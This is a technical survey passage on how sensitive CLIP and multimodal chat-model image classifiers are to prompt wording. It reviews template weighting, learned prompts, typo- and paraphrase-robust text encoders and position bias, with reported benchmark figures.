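$$s_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_c\left[f_n\cdot w_{c,p}-\frac{E^{\text{web}}_{c,p}+E^{\text{test}}_{c,p}}{2}\right]$$

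Here $s_p$ is the score of template $p$, $f_n$ is the embedding of test image $n$, and $N$ is the number of test images. $E^{\text{web}}_{c,p}$ is the prompt's average similarity to 20,000 images from LAION-400M, and $E^{\text{test}}_{c,p}$ is its average similarity to the test images. The method then applies a softmax to the scores to get the weights. The softmax matters because a large pool contains many poor templates, which together can outweigh the few good ones if their weights are only slightly lower.

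The pool had 247 templates, collected from sets written for many datasets. Over 16 datasets, CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 66.06% accuracy with equal weights and 67.44% with ZPE's weights. Templates written by hand for each dataset averaged slightly less than ZPE, at 67.29%. The bias correction accounts for 0.54 points. Keeping only the highest-scoring templates raised the average to 67.73%, but Allingham and colleagues chose the cut-offs by comparing accuracies on the test datasets, so that version used labels indirectly.

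ZPE uses the same weights for every image in a dataset. AutoCLIP, the method of Metzen and colleagues, chooses new ones for each image:

1. It classifies the image with equal weights, which gives a score $p(c\mid x)$ for each class.
2. For each template, it averages the similarities between the image and the class prompts, counting likely classes more: $a_p=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,f\cdot w_{c,p}$.
3. It sets the weights in proportion to $\exp(\lambda a_p)$ and classifies the image again.

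$\lambda$ controls how unequal the weights are. AutoCLIP sets it separately for each image so that the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is 85% of its maximum. With 100 templates, this equals the entropy of about 50 equally weighted templates. On pictures of food, "A photo of" tended to get a high weight and "A tattoo of" a low one.

AutoCLIP was more accurate than weighting templates equally in 840 of 990 combinations of model, dataset and prompts, with an average gain of 0.45 points. The gain rose from 0.06 points with four templates to 0.57 with 200. Average accuracy fell only on EuroSAT, by 0.24 points. Metzen and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embeddings of satellite images contain too little information to determine which templates fit. AutoCLIP lacks ZPE's bias correction, so a template with a common word could still get too much weight.

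Another way to use the image is to work out its context first. An and colleagues do this in PerceptionCLIP, which considers attributes such as background, image quality and orientation. CLIP scores each possible context $z$, then classifies the image with prompts that mention that context, and the method combines the results:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)$$

CLIP correctly detected whether an image had undergone a particular alteration about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the contexts CLIP inferred raised classification accuracy on altered images as much as using the correct ones.

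On ordinary ImageNet images, combining three attributes gave 68.80% accuracy, compared with 68.32% for OpenAI's 80 templates. An and colleagues combined the attributes that had worked best, so this comparison may slightly favour their method. On EuroSAT, adding context to a template written for satellite images raised accuracy from 54.94% to 59.23%.

The right template can also depend on the class. "An aerial view of" suits an airport better than an apple, even when both are in the label set. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CARPRT*, therefore give each class its own weights. For every template, their method classifies a collection of unlabelled images and treats the predictions as provisional labels. It then computes

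$$r_{p,c}=\text{average of } f_n\cdot w_{c,p} \text{ over the images that template } p \text{ assigns to class } c$$

and applies a softmax to these averages across the templates, separately for each class. The resulting weights determine how much each template counts towards that class's score.

With the same 247 templates and CLIP ViT-B/16, the average accuracy over eleven datasets was as follows:

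| Weights | Average | Pets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 64.26% | 79.46% | 67.59% |
| One weight per template, in the style of ZPE | 65.13% | 82.38% | 68.28% |
| CARPRT, one weight per template and class | 67.45% | 89.13% | 68.59% |
| Templates selected by hand | 65.34% | 88.91% | 68.31% |

The comparison with ZPE isn't quite fair, because Dong and colleagues left out ZPE's bias correction, which needs images from outside the dataset. A cleaner test averages CARPRT's own weights over the classes, so that each template again has a single weight. The averaging lowered accuracy by 2.39 points on average, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from weighting templates differently for each class.

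With class-specific weights, a shift that a template gives to every class no longer cancels completely, so a class can gain an advantage if its weights favour templates that give every class a high similarity. The provisional labels can also be wrong, which Dong and colleagues suggest is one cause of the smaller gains they report on aircraft models.

### Disagreement between prompts as a warning

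Averaging discards information about how much the predictions varied between prompts. If a classifier predicts "crane" with 78 of 80 templates, that prediction is probably more reliable than if it predicts "crane" with 41 and "heron" with 39. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, use this variation to find predictions that may be wrong, without labelled images.

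The confidence score is the share of templates that give the same prediction as the bare class names. The method can also pick out a doubtful set of images without a chosen cut-off. It compares the predictions of four classifiers, built from the bare names, the first 40 of OpenAI's templates, the last 40, and all 80. It also classifies a mirror image of the picture. If any of the predictions differ, the image goes into the doubtful set.

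Disagreement separated right from wrong predictions much better than the highest similarity did. On ImageNet, a confidence score based on disagreement ranked a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the highest similarity. Similarity is a poor guide partly because some classes have high similarity to images of all kinds. The class with the highest average similarity was "fig", perhaps because captions often use "fig." for "figure".

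With bare class names, CLIP ViT-B/16 was right on 64.18% of all images but only 21.58% of the doubtful ones. The published accuracies imply that about 21% of the images were doubtful and that accuracy on the rest was about 76%, so the warning flagged a little under half of all the errors. They also imply that the predictions of the two ensembles, each built from half of OpenAI's template list, differed on at most 21% of the images.

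Ge and colleagues then reconsider the five most likely classes for each doubtful image, using WordNet to improve the class names. They add a broader category, since "tusker" alone scores lower than "Asian elephant" on most pictures of tuskers. They also try narrower categories, because most of the pictures labelled "balloon" show hot-air balloons. The prompts follow the pattern "{child} which is a kind of {parent}", and each class gets the highest score from its prompts.

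This raised accuracy to 38.71% on the doubtful images and 67.78% on all images. Averaging OpenAI's 80 templates alone did slightly better, with 41.05% and 68.48%. Using both methods gave 42.09% and 68.86%, so adding the better names to averaging raised overall accuracy by only 0.38 points. The warning signal is still useful for deciding which images a person should check.

### What averaging can't repair

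Every prompt for a class in an ordinary ensemble contains the same class name, so two classes that are both called "crane" remain tied. If a user names birds in Latin, the rare name appears in all 80 prompts. An attacker who misspells a class name also changes every prompt for that class, so averaging the prompts reduces the effect far less than if the attacker had changed only one template. Descriptions from a language model can add more familiar words, but they may also describe the wrong meaning of the name. Pratt and colleagues had to ask GPT-3 about a "pet boxer" to avoid descriptions of an athlete.

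Averaging can't add a missing class either. Every prompt is used with the same label set, so all of them can lead to the same wrong prediction, and there may then be no disagreement to signal the error.

The templates in a pool can also share a fault. Most of the 247 templates in Allingham and colleagues' pool were written for datasets other than Pets. On Pets, averaging them equally gave 80.87% accuracy, compared with 87.74% for "A photo of {}." alone. ZPE's weights raised accuracy to 86.81%, still below that of the single template. Although the class names and templates stayed the same, this reweighting must have changed at least 5.9% of the predictions.

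## Can prompts or text encoders be trained to depend less on wording?

Training can either replace the hand-written template with a prompt fitted to the task or change the text encoder so that equivalent texts get similar embeddings. Fitted prompts raise accuracy a lot on the classes used for fitting but often lower it on other classes, and they still contain a class name that someone has to choose. Training the encoder addresses wording more directly and has made CLIP more resistant to typos and slightly more consistent across paraphrases, but the tests used news articles and image searches rather than class prompts.

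### Learning the template from labelled images

Zhou and colleagues proposed Context Optimization (CoOp) so that users would no longer have to choose a template by trial and error. CLIP's text encoder turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers before processing it, so it can also accept vectors that match no word. A CoOp prompt for class $i$ is

$$t_i=[v_1,v_2,\ldots,v_M,c_i]$$

where $c_i$ stands for the word vectors of the class name, and $v_1$ to $v_M$ are context vectors that take the place of "a photo of a". Training works as follows:

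1. Fill the context vectors with small random numbers.
2. Pass every class's prompt through the text encoder to get the class weights $w_i$.
3. Classify a few labelled images and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the score of the correct class.
4. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the text encoder and adjust the context vectors to lower the loss. Both encoders stay frozen.
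5. Repeat from step 2, for up to 200 passes through the images.

With 16 shared context vectors, training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. Users can also learn separate context vectors for each class, which worked better on some specialised datasets but needed more images.

With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets. The gain was more than 45 points on EuroSAT and more than 20 on textures, but only 4.77 on ImageNet and little or none on Pets and Food101.

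Much of this improvement comes from having labelled images. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings, without any text, did about as well as CoOp on EuroSAT and textures. The text helps most when labelled images are scarce. CoOp needed two images per class to clearly beat the hand-written prompts on average, while the linear classifier needed more than four to match them.

### Classes that training left out

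A learned prompt should work with any class name, as a hand-written template does. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this by splitting each dataset's classes in half and learning a prompt from one half, with 16 images per class. The table shows average accuracy over 11 datasets for CLIP ViT-B/16. In each of the first two columns, the label set contains only the classes named in that column's heading.

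| Prompt | Classes used in training | Other classes | All classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 69.34% | 74.22% | 65.22% |
| CoOp | 82.69% | 63.22% | 65.55% |
| CoCoOp | 80.47% | 71.69% | 69.13% |

CoOp's learned prompts were 13 points more accurate than hand-written prompts on the classes used in training, but 11 points less accurate on other classes. On texture classes not used in training, accuracy fell from 59.90% with hand-written prompts to 41.18% with CoOp. The comparison slightly favours the hand-written prompts, because OpenAI had tuned them knowing all the classes.

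CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) is the remedy proposed in the same paper. A small extra network turns the image's embedding into a vector, and CoCoOp adds that vector to every context vector. Each image therefore gets its own prompts, which makes the context less dependent on the classes seen in training. Simply giving CoOp more context vectors lowered its score on the unseen half of ImageNet from 67.88% with four vectors to 65.34% with 60, while CoCoOp scored 70.43%.

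CoCoOp still did worse than hand-written prompts on unseen classes in seven of the 11 datasets. It is also slow, because it has to run every class prompt through the text encoder again for each image instead of computing the class weights once and reusing them.

CoCoOp's advantage over CoOp was much smaller in a later comparison. *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested both with ResNet-50, four images per class and 16 context vectors. Average accuracy on unseen classes was 69.05% with hand-written prompts, 58.75% with CoOp and 60.42% with CoCoOp.

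Ma and colleagues also investigated why learned prompts fail. On Caltech101, accuracy on new images of the training classes rose early in training and then fell, while accuracy on unseen classes fell throughout. They suspected that the prompt first picks up useful features and then irrelevant details of the few training images. To check, they saved the prompt after every pass through the training images and found the main direction in which it moved during passes 1 to 10 and during passes 31 to 50. On four datasets, the two directions were almost at right angles, with inner products between −0.01 and −0.06.

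This shows that the direction changed, but not that the later direction was harmful. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle. In a more informative experiment, Ma and colleagues retrained the prompt on Caltech101 with one image per class, allowing it to move only in the early directions or only in the late ones. With the early directions, accuracy rose and stayed high. With the late ones, it rose and then fell, much as it does in ordinary CoOp. The late directions therefore seem to cause the overfitting, although the experiment doesn't show which details the prompt had learned.

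Restricting training to the early directions raised average accuracy on unseen classes from 58.75% to 62.30%. Ma and colleagues then added a second loss,

$$L_{\text{anchor}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-w_i\cdot w_i^{*}\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the embedding of class $i$'s learned prompt, $w_i^{*}$ is the average embedding from OpenAI's 80 hand-written templates, and the sum covers $n$ classes that have no training images. This raised accuracy to 66.91%, still about two points below hand-written prompts. In this test, the method had the names of the unseen classes during training, which a user who adds classes later wouldn't have. And the learned prompt generalises better precisely because the loss pulls it back towards human wording.

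*CoCoA-Mix* (Hong, Lee and Myung, 2025) also keeps a hand-written prompt, but as part of an ensemble. For each class, it takes a weighted average of the similarities from the learned prompts and from "a photo of a {}". The learned prompts get more weight for the classes they were trained on and less for the others. The method sets the lower weights without knowing future class names by using random words or strings as stand-ins and making the learned prompt less confident on them than the hand-written one. It also adds $1-p(y\mid x)$ to the training loss. This term's gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is largest when the correct class has a probability of about 50% and a small change could decide the prediction.

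Hong and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights, the mixture's expected loss is at most the weighted average of the individual prompts' losses. The mixture therefore can't have a higher expected loss than its worst prompt, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it beats its best one, since a weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

They report that their method improves on zero-shot CLIP by 15.28% when half the classes are unseen and by 3.28% when the prompt moves to a different dataset. Both figures are for the harmonic mean $2ab/(a+b)$ of accuracy on training classes ($a$) and new classes ($b$). In the table above, CoCoOp had a higher harmonic mean than hand-written prompts (75.83% against 71.70%) but was less accurate on new classes, so the improvement alone is not enough to conclude that the mixture beats hand-written prompts on new classes.

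### Tuning the prompt on each image, without labels

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, avoid the need for labelled images by adjusting the prompt separately for each test image. The method, TPT, starts from the word vectors of "a photo of a" and works as follows:

1. Make 63 random crops of the image and classify all of them, along with the original.
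2. Keep the tenth of these 64 predictions that have the lowest entropy, meaning that the scores are concentrated on few classes.
3. Average the kept scores to get $\bar p$, and adjust the four word vectors by one training step to reduce the entropy $-\sum_i \bar p_i\log\bar p_i$.
4. Classify the image with the adjusted prompt.

The entropy of the average is low only if the predictions for the crops are confident and agree. The table shows accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/16. The second column gives the average accuracy on four other test sets with ImageNet classes, including sketches and artistic renditions.

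| Prompt | ImageNet | Other ImageNet-style sets | Ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a" | 66.73% | 57.20% | 63.58% |
| Average of 80 templates | 68.34% | 59.42% | 64.59% |
| CoOp, trained on ImageNet | 71.51% | 59.28% | 63.88% |
| CoCoOp, trained on ImageNet | 71.02% | 59.91% | 64.63% |
| TPT | 68.98% | 60.81% | 65.10% |

TPT did best on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, but it beat the 80 templates by only about half a point. Its lead over CoCoOp there is also doubtful, because the CoCoOp paper reports 65.74% for the same kind of test.

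The gain may come more from the crops than from the new prompt. Discarding the uncertain crops accounts for 1.38 of the 3.08 points that TPT gained with ResNet-50, averaged over ImageNet and the four similar sets. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) presents a method that combines the embeddings of the crops without adjusting any prompt, and reports that it is more accurate and much faster than test-time prompt tuning. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' tests of defences against altered images, averaging the predictions for the crops was as accurate on ordinary images as an earlier method that adapts the prompt.

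A low-entropy prediction can also be wrong. If the classifier assigns most of the crops it is confident about to the same wrong class, tuning makes it more confident in that error. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes these "overconfident" wrong outputs as a weakness of tuning on unlabelled images, and reports better results on 15 datasets with a version that corrects for it.

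TPT makes the predictions for different crops agree, but its objective does not do the same for different wordings. One step also leaves the prompt close to where it started. The optimiser moves each number by about 0.005 in its first step, so a word vector of 512 numbers moves by about $0.005\times\sqrt{512}$, or 0.11. By comparison, two of the random vectors that CoOp starts from are typically 0.64 apart. If real word vectors are similarly spread out, a prompt that starts as "a photo of a" stays much closer to that wording than to most others.

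### Learned prompts that people can read

A search through real tokens produces prompts made of words. For example, Wang and colleagues' CLIP-Auto produced "lovely picture show the", though its prompts are barely sentences.

*IPO* (Du, Sun and Snoek, 2024) uses a language model to write the prompt templates. In each of 100 rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo proposes five templates, and the software measures their accuracy and loss on labelled images. The next request to GPT-3.5 Turbo includes the 20 best templates so far, with their scores. With only one image per class, the request also includes written descriptions of the images.

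For flowers, the search produced the template "Identify the unique visual features of the {} flower accurately". It scored 79.6% on classes left out of the search, compared with 76.7% for "a photo of a {}." Du and colleagues also report that their templates did 10.29% better than CoOp on unseen classes. The direct comparison on flowers is more informative, because CoOp scored 11 points below hand-written prompts in the earlier test.

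A person can check such a template for mistakes, but it is still sensitive to wording. Du and colleagues tried deleting different words from it, and each deletion lowered its accuracy. Cutting "of a" from the hand-written template "a photo of a {}." also changed accuracy, raising it from 76.72% to 77.25%.

### Does a learned prompt remove the sensitivity or hide it?

One result suggests that the words used to initialize a prompt stop mattering after training. Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp with four context vectors on 11 datasets, starting either from random numbers or from "a photo of a". Average accuracy was 72.65% in both cases, but the two versions could still have predicted different classes for many images.

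Learning a prompt replaces the choice of wording with other choices, such as the number of context vectors. Zhou and colleagues also took prompts learned on ImageNet photographs and tested them on black-and-white sketches of the same classes. With ResNet-50, a hand-written template scored 33.32% on the sketches. A learned prompt with four context vectors did better, at 34.67%, but one with 16 did worse, at 32.74%.

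The choice of training images can matter far more. Shu and colleagues took a prompt that CoOp had learned on textures and used it to classify flowers. Accuracy was 33.41%, compared with 61.75% for a hand-written prompt, so at least 28.3% of the predictions changed. A learned prompt is still a single template, and on a task it wasn't trained for, it can lower accuracy more than most hand-written ones.

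Learned prompts are also harder to inspect than handwritten ones. When Zhou and colleagues looked up the real tokens closest to the learned vectors, they found a few relevant ones, such as "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, among fragments that made no sense together. Even the nearest tokens are only a rough guide, because they may not affect the encoder in the same way as the vectors. Du and colleagues found that deleting some or all of the learned vectors from CoOp and CoCoOp prompts raised accuracy on unseen flower classes, so the vectors had been lowering accuracy on those classes in a way that nobody could have noticed by reading the prompts.

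The class name also remains in the prompt as ordinary text, so changing "sofa" to "couch" after training still changes $c_i$ and therefore the class's embedding. Training with one fixed name per class doesn't optimize the context vectors to make the two names equivalent. A direct test would be to rename the classes after training and count how many predictions change, then do the same for a hand-written template. The accuracies published for these methods don't measure the effect of renaming.

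### Training the text encoder to tolerate typing errors

Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who measured how badly character edits affect CLIP, also trained text encoders to resist them. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{S_i'}\;\lVert g_0(S_i)-g_\theta(S_i')\rVert^2$$

Here $S_i$ is a caption, $S_i'$ is an edited version of it, $g_0$ is the original text encoder and $g_\theta$ is the encoder being trained. The edit may change at most $k$ characters and, in the final version, may not create a new English word. The new encoder thus learns to map the worst misspelling of a caption to the original encoder's embedding of the correct spelling. Because the target is an existing embedding, training needs no images, and the new encoder still works with CLIP's image encoder.

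Training needs new misspellings at every step, so LEAF uses a faster version of the Charmer attack's search, with randomly chosen positions and characters:

1. Pick 50 random positions in the caption, put a space in each one in turn, and keep the position that moves the embedding furthest from its target.
2. Try 50 random characters in that position and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest.

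This takes 100 trials per caption regardless of length, so the software can process many captions together. On a small version of CLIP, finding misspellings for 128 captions took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer. The resulting encoders were almost equally resistant, classifying 59.8% and 60.2% of AG-News articles correctly after one edit.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the text encoder of the larger ViT-L/14 on 80,000 captions with one edit each. This raised its accuracy on AG-News after one adversarial edit from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training on random misspellings, without searching for harmful ones, improved accuracy by 9.9 points, about half as much as the full method. The trained encoder also outperformed the original on text with up to five edits, although training used only one.

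With the ban on new words, training lowered ImageNet accuracy very little. Without it, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, even though the class prompts in that test contained no errors. This is probably because the encoder had to treat different words as misspellings of each other. Suppose the encoder is trained to match the text "beer" to both $a$, the original embedding of "beer", and $b$, the original embedding of "bear". The vector $u$ that minimises $\lVert u-a\rVert^2+\lVert u-b\rVert^2$ is the midpoint $(a+b)/2$. Pulling the embeddings of two class names towards the same point shrinks the margin between them.

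An encoder trained to resist misspellings will not necessarily resist paraphrases. The number of character edits is a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. Turning "photo" into "picture" takes five edits and turning "couch" into "sofa" takes four, while turning "cat" into "car" takes only one. LEAF's objective also preserves the original encoder's embeddings of correctly spelt text. If the original encoder puts "couch" and "sofa" too far apart, a perfectly trained LEAF encoder will do the same. Tran and Rossetto found that an encoder trained on altered characters gave steadier search results overall, so there may be some wider benefit, although the objective isn't designed to produce it.

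### Training the text encoder on paraphrases

*Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing* presents ParaCLIP, a method that fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder directly on paraphrases. It starts with web captions, which often contain product codes and stray punctuation. A language model rewrites each caption in plain language, then rewrites the result while avoiding the words already used. In one example, "reversible" became "can be flipped over". The researchers made five million sets, each containing an image, its caption and two paraphrases.

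They then trained the text encoder with the image encoder frozen. The loss has three parts, all of the contrastive kind used to train CLIP:

$$L=L_1(\text{image},\text{second paraphrase})+L_2(\text{caption},\text{first paraphrase})+L_3(\text{first paraphrase},\text{second paraphrase})$$

The first part keeps the texts aligned with the images. The last two pull texts with the same meaning together and push other texts away.

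For the main test, the researchers ran each of 4,155 image searches twice, once with the original query and once with a paraphrase that people had checked. The overlap score in the table compares the top ten results from the two searches, giving more weight to the highest-ranked images. All rows use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32.

| What the text encoder was trained on | Overlap | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
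| No further training | 67.2% | 63.4% |
| Images with their original captions | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| Images with captions and both paraphrases | 71.3% | 64.1% |
| Captions and paraphrases, without images | 70.5% | 56.7% |
| ParaCLIP | 72.2% | 63.5% |

ParaCLIP raised the overlap by 5.0 points without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Further training on the original captions alone accounts for 1.7 points of that gain, and using the paraphrases as extra captions added 2.4. The losses that compare texts with each other added less than a point. Training on text alone lowered ImageNet accuracy by 6.7 points, so pulling paraphrases together can damage a classifier if nothing ties the texts to the images. The full method also lowered ImageNet accuracy by one point when applied to an OpenCLIP model trained on two billion pairs.

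The improvement is modest. A second measure, the number of images that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct images across the two, rose from 57.7% to 63.3%. For lists of ten, that is roughly 7.3 shared images before training and 7.8 after, so a user who paraphrases a query would still see about two of the ten images replaced.

ParaCLIP is the closest existing remedy for sensitivity to wording, but it is unknown whether it makes predictions more consistent across reworded class prompts, because its ImageNet test measured only accuracy. Any benefit for rewritten web captions may not carry over to class names in short templates, which are a different kind of text.

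### Can anyone guarantee a prediction against rewording?

A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under every change of a certain kind. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, ICML 2026) provides one for CLIP, but it covers changes to the image's embedding rather than the prompt's wording. Two texts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a direction of change. The method moves the image's embedding in that direction and calculates exactly where the predicted class changes. In this example, the prediction stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way and then becomes "samosa".

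The class prompts stay fixed, so the certificate does not cover rewording them. Its result also depends on wording, because a different phrase for "triangular" would define a different direction.

A user can often guarantee that a prediction won't change across a set of class-text wordings by testing them all, since each test takes little computation. If an image gets the same prediction with all 80 of OpenAI's templates, switching among them cannot change it. Single-character edits are also few enough to check. With an alphabet of 100 characters, "A photo of a bear" has about 3,500, so ten classes with prompts of that length require testing about 35,000 short texts. No single-character edit to any one prompt can change the prediction if none lowers the predicted class's similarity to the image below a rival's or raises a rival's above it. Paraphrases are harder because nobody can list them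 all, and no published bound limits how far an acceptable paraphrase can move a prompt's embedding.

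## Are classifiers built from multimodal chat models less sensitive to wording?

Chat models haven't proved consistently less sensitive to wording than CLIP. In the largest test of reworded instructions, accuracy on traffic signs varied by 25 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. Like CLIP, chat models depend on the label set and have trouble with negation. Their answers can also change with the order of the options or the requested answer format, and sometimes they refuse to answer. But some make good use of a written definition of a class. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 to 2025, and the tests on newer models use different tasks.

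### From a written answer to a class

To classify an image with a chat model, the user supplies the image, an instruction and usually a list of options. The model generates an answer, and a rule written by the user maps the answer to a class. CLIP doesn't need this rule because it can only return a class from the list.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, put all 1,000 ImageNet class names in the prompt and told each model to choose one. They tried two rules for mapping the model's answer to a class. The first counts anything but an exact match as an error. The second uses a text encoder to find the class name closest to the answer.

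| Model | Answers not on the list | Accuracy, exact match | Accuracy, closest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% |

GPT-4o is a 2024 OpenAI model, and the other three models have downloadable weights. For the same set of model answers, changing the rule for mapping answers to classes has little effect on InternVL3.5's accuracy but changes LLaVA-OneVision's by more than nine points.

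The second rule also brings back sensitivity to templates. In another test, the models named the main object without seeing a list, and the text encoder matched each answer to a class. For Qwen3-VL, putting the text into several templates and averaging the embeddings raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.7%, although the chat model's answers stayed the same.

The requested format can matter even more. On a sample of 625 images, Kisel and colleagues asked models for either the class name or its number in the list. LLaVA-OneVision was right 42.6% of the time with names and 7.7% with numbers, Qwen3-VL 64.2% and 48.0%, and GPT-4o 74.2% and 70.2%. All three models gave only numbers that were on the list, so the lower accuracy came from wrong answers, not from answers the software couldn't read.

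### Why the flip condition no longer applies

Unlike CLIP, a chat model processes the image and the text together. For a yes-or-no question, the closest counterpart to CLIP's margin is

$$m(x,q)=\log p(\text{yes}\mid x,q)-\log p(\text{no}\mid x,q)$$

where $x$ is the image and $q$ is the question. If the model always gives the more probable answer, rewording $q$ flips the answer when $m$ changes sign. But $m$ isn't a product of an image vector and a class vector, so nobody can work out the effect of a rewording from the text alone.

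In a chat model, the list of labels is also part of the input, so adding or moving one label could change the choice between two others. In CLIP, this can happen only in a tie.

*PSF-Med* traces some flips to a feature inside MedGemma-4B, the medical model whose answers about X-rays changed with paraphrasing. The feature is strongly active for formal questions such as "Is there evidence of X?" and weakly active or inactive for casual ones such as "Can you see X?" Formal wording makes the model more likely to answer "no". Removing the feature's contribution to the change in 158 flipped answers restored 45% of the original margin on average and reversed 23 of the flips. The feature therefore causes some of the sensitivity but not most of the flips.

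They also rewrote every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 12.4%. As with a CLIP template, the finding's name may still vary, for example between "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung".

### Ten wordings of one instruction

Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026), in *MYOPIA*, tested GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen-VL Max and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 11B Vision on 901 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They wrote ten versions of the classification instruction for each dataset, varying the formality and length but always asking for a class number.

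| Dataset | Model | Prompt in the main results | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | GPT-4o | 71.14% | 59.67% | 45.84% | 71.14% |
| | LLaMA 3.2 | 37.07% | 16.57% | 5.99% | 37.07% |
| | Qwen-VL Max | 47.06% | 35.84% | 5.55% | 47.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | GPT-4o | 87.90% | 87.08% | 79.90% | 89.70% |
| | LLaMA 3.2 | 36.70% | 42.13% | 36.10% | 51.00% |
| | Qwen-VL Max | 77.60% | 71.01% | 50.10% | 78.80% |

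GPT-4o's traffic-sign figures cover eight prompts, because two runs stopped early.

On traffic signs, the prompt used in the main results was the best of the ten for all three models. This affects the paper's main comparison, between asking for the class directly and leading the model through a decision tree of simpler questions. With the tree, LLaMA's accuracy was 33.19%, lower than the 37.07% it reached with the main prompt but twice its average over the ten prompts. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025), an earlier comparison on the same two datasets, also tried ten prompts but then used one with average accuracy.

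Some of the errors may be correct answers in a form that the software couldn't read. Mesabah and colleagues count unreadable answers as errors and don't report how many each prompt produced, so readers can't directly separate them from wrong answers, but the scores give some clues. For Qwen-VL Max on traffic signs, seven prompts scored between 45.8% and 47.1%, while the other three scored 5.6%, 11.9% and 17.3%. On CIFAR-10, seven scored between 76.5% and 78.8%, and three between 50.1% and 57.0%. Mesabah and colleagues suspect that in the worst cases the model didn't follow the requested format. Without the three low-scoring prompts, its accuracy varied by only 1.2 points on traffic signs and 2.3 on CIFAR-10, about as much as CLIP's does between sensible templates on ImageNet.

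GPT-4o's results on traffic signs look different, with its eight scores spread fairly evenly between 45.8% and 71.1% and no group of sudden failures. In the decision-tree test on the same images, 9.9% of its runs ended with an unreadable answer. If the worst direct prompt had a similar rate, unreadable answers would explain less than half of the 25-point range. This comparison is rough because the tree asks several questions per image and the direct prompt asks one.

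A model can also identify the sign correctly but give the wrong number. Kisel and colleagues' results suggest this can be a large source of error, and counting unreadable answers wouldn't reveal it.

Randomness adds to the variation caused by wording. Chat models usually sample each token, and a temperature setting controls how often they choose a less probable one. Mesabah and colleagues ran the ten prompts at a temperature of 0.7. When they lowered it to 0 with the main prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on traffic signs changed by only 0.2 points, but LLaMA's fell from 37.1% to 23.9%.

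### Logically equivalent questions

Paraphrased instructions may differ slightly in meaning. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* by using logically equivalent questions. Their benchmark, TableTest, has 4,032 computer-generated images of two objects side by side on a table. The table below shows four ways to ask about an image in which A is to the left of B. The accuracies are averages over Idefics2, InstructBLIP and Llama 3.2 11B.

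| Question | Position of the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Is A to the left of or to the right of B? | First | 89% |
| Is A to the right of or to the left of B? | Second | 66% |
| Is B to the left of or to the right of A? | Second | 70% |
| Is B to the right of or to the left of A? | First | 88% |

Accuracy was about 20 points higher when the right answer came first. Llama 3.2 did well with all four versions, averaging 98%, so the difference came from the other two models. Khemlani and colleagues suspected that these models favoured the first option. They tested this by adding an irrelevant third option, "inside of", but the four new versions scored between 69% and 76% with no clear pattern. A simple preference for the first option therefore doesn't fully explain the result.

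Llama 3.2 was sensitive to the type of question instead. It scored 98% on the questions above but 74% when it had to fill in "left" or "right" in a sentence about the same images. When it was told to pick a statement that was not true, it scored 44%. Two of the four statements were false, so guessing would have given 50%. The other two models also scored below 50%, which resembles CLIP's difficulty with negation.

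Other experiments confirm that the order of options matters for some models. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) compares models' accuracy when the right answer is placed in each position. For LLaVA-family models, accuracy in the worst position was between 33% and 67% of accuracy in the best, and the first position was always the best. For Qwen models, the ratio was at least 85%.

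A user can reduce the effect by asking several times with the options in different positions and averaging the results, much like a prompt ensemble. *Bits or permutations?* (2026), which reviews work on text-only language models, reports that this often improves accuracy. It also cites a test in which position bias was detectable only in models whose accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%. Above that range, models make too few errors for the bias to be easily detected.

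### Classroom engagement, refusals and collapse into one class

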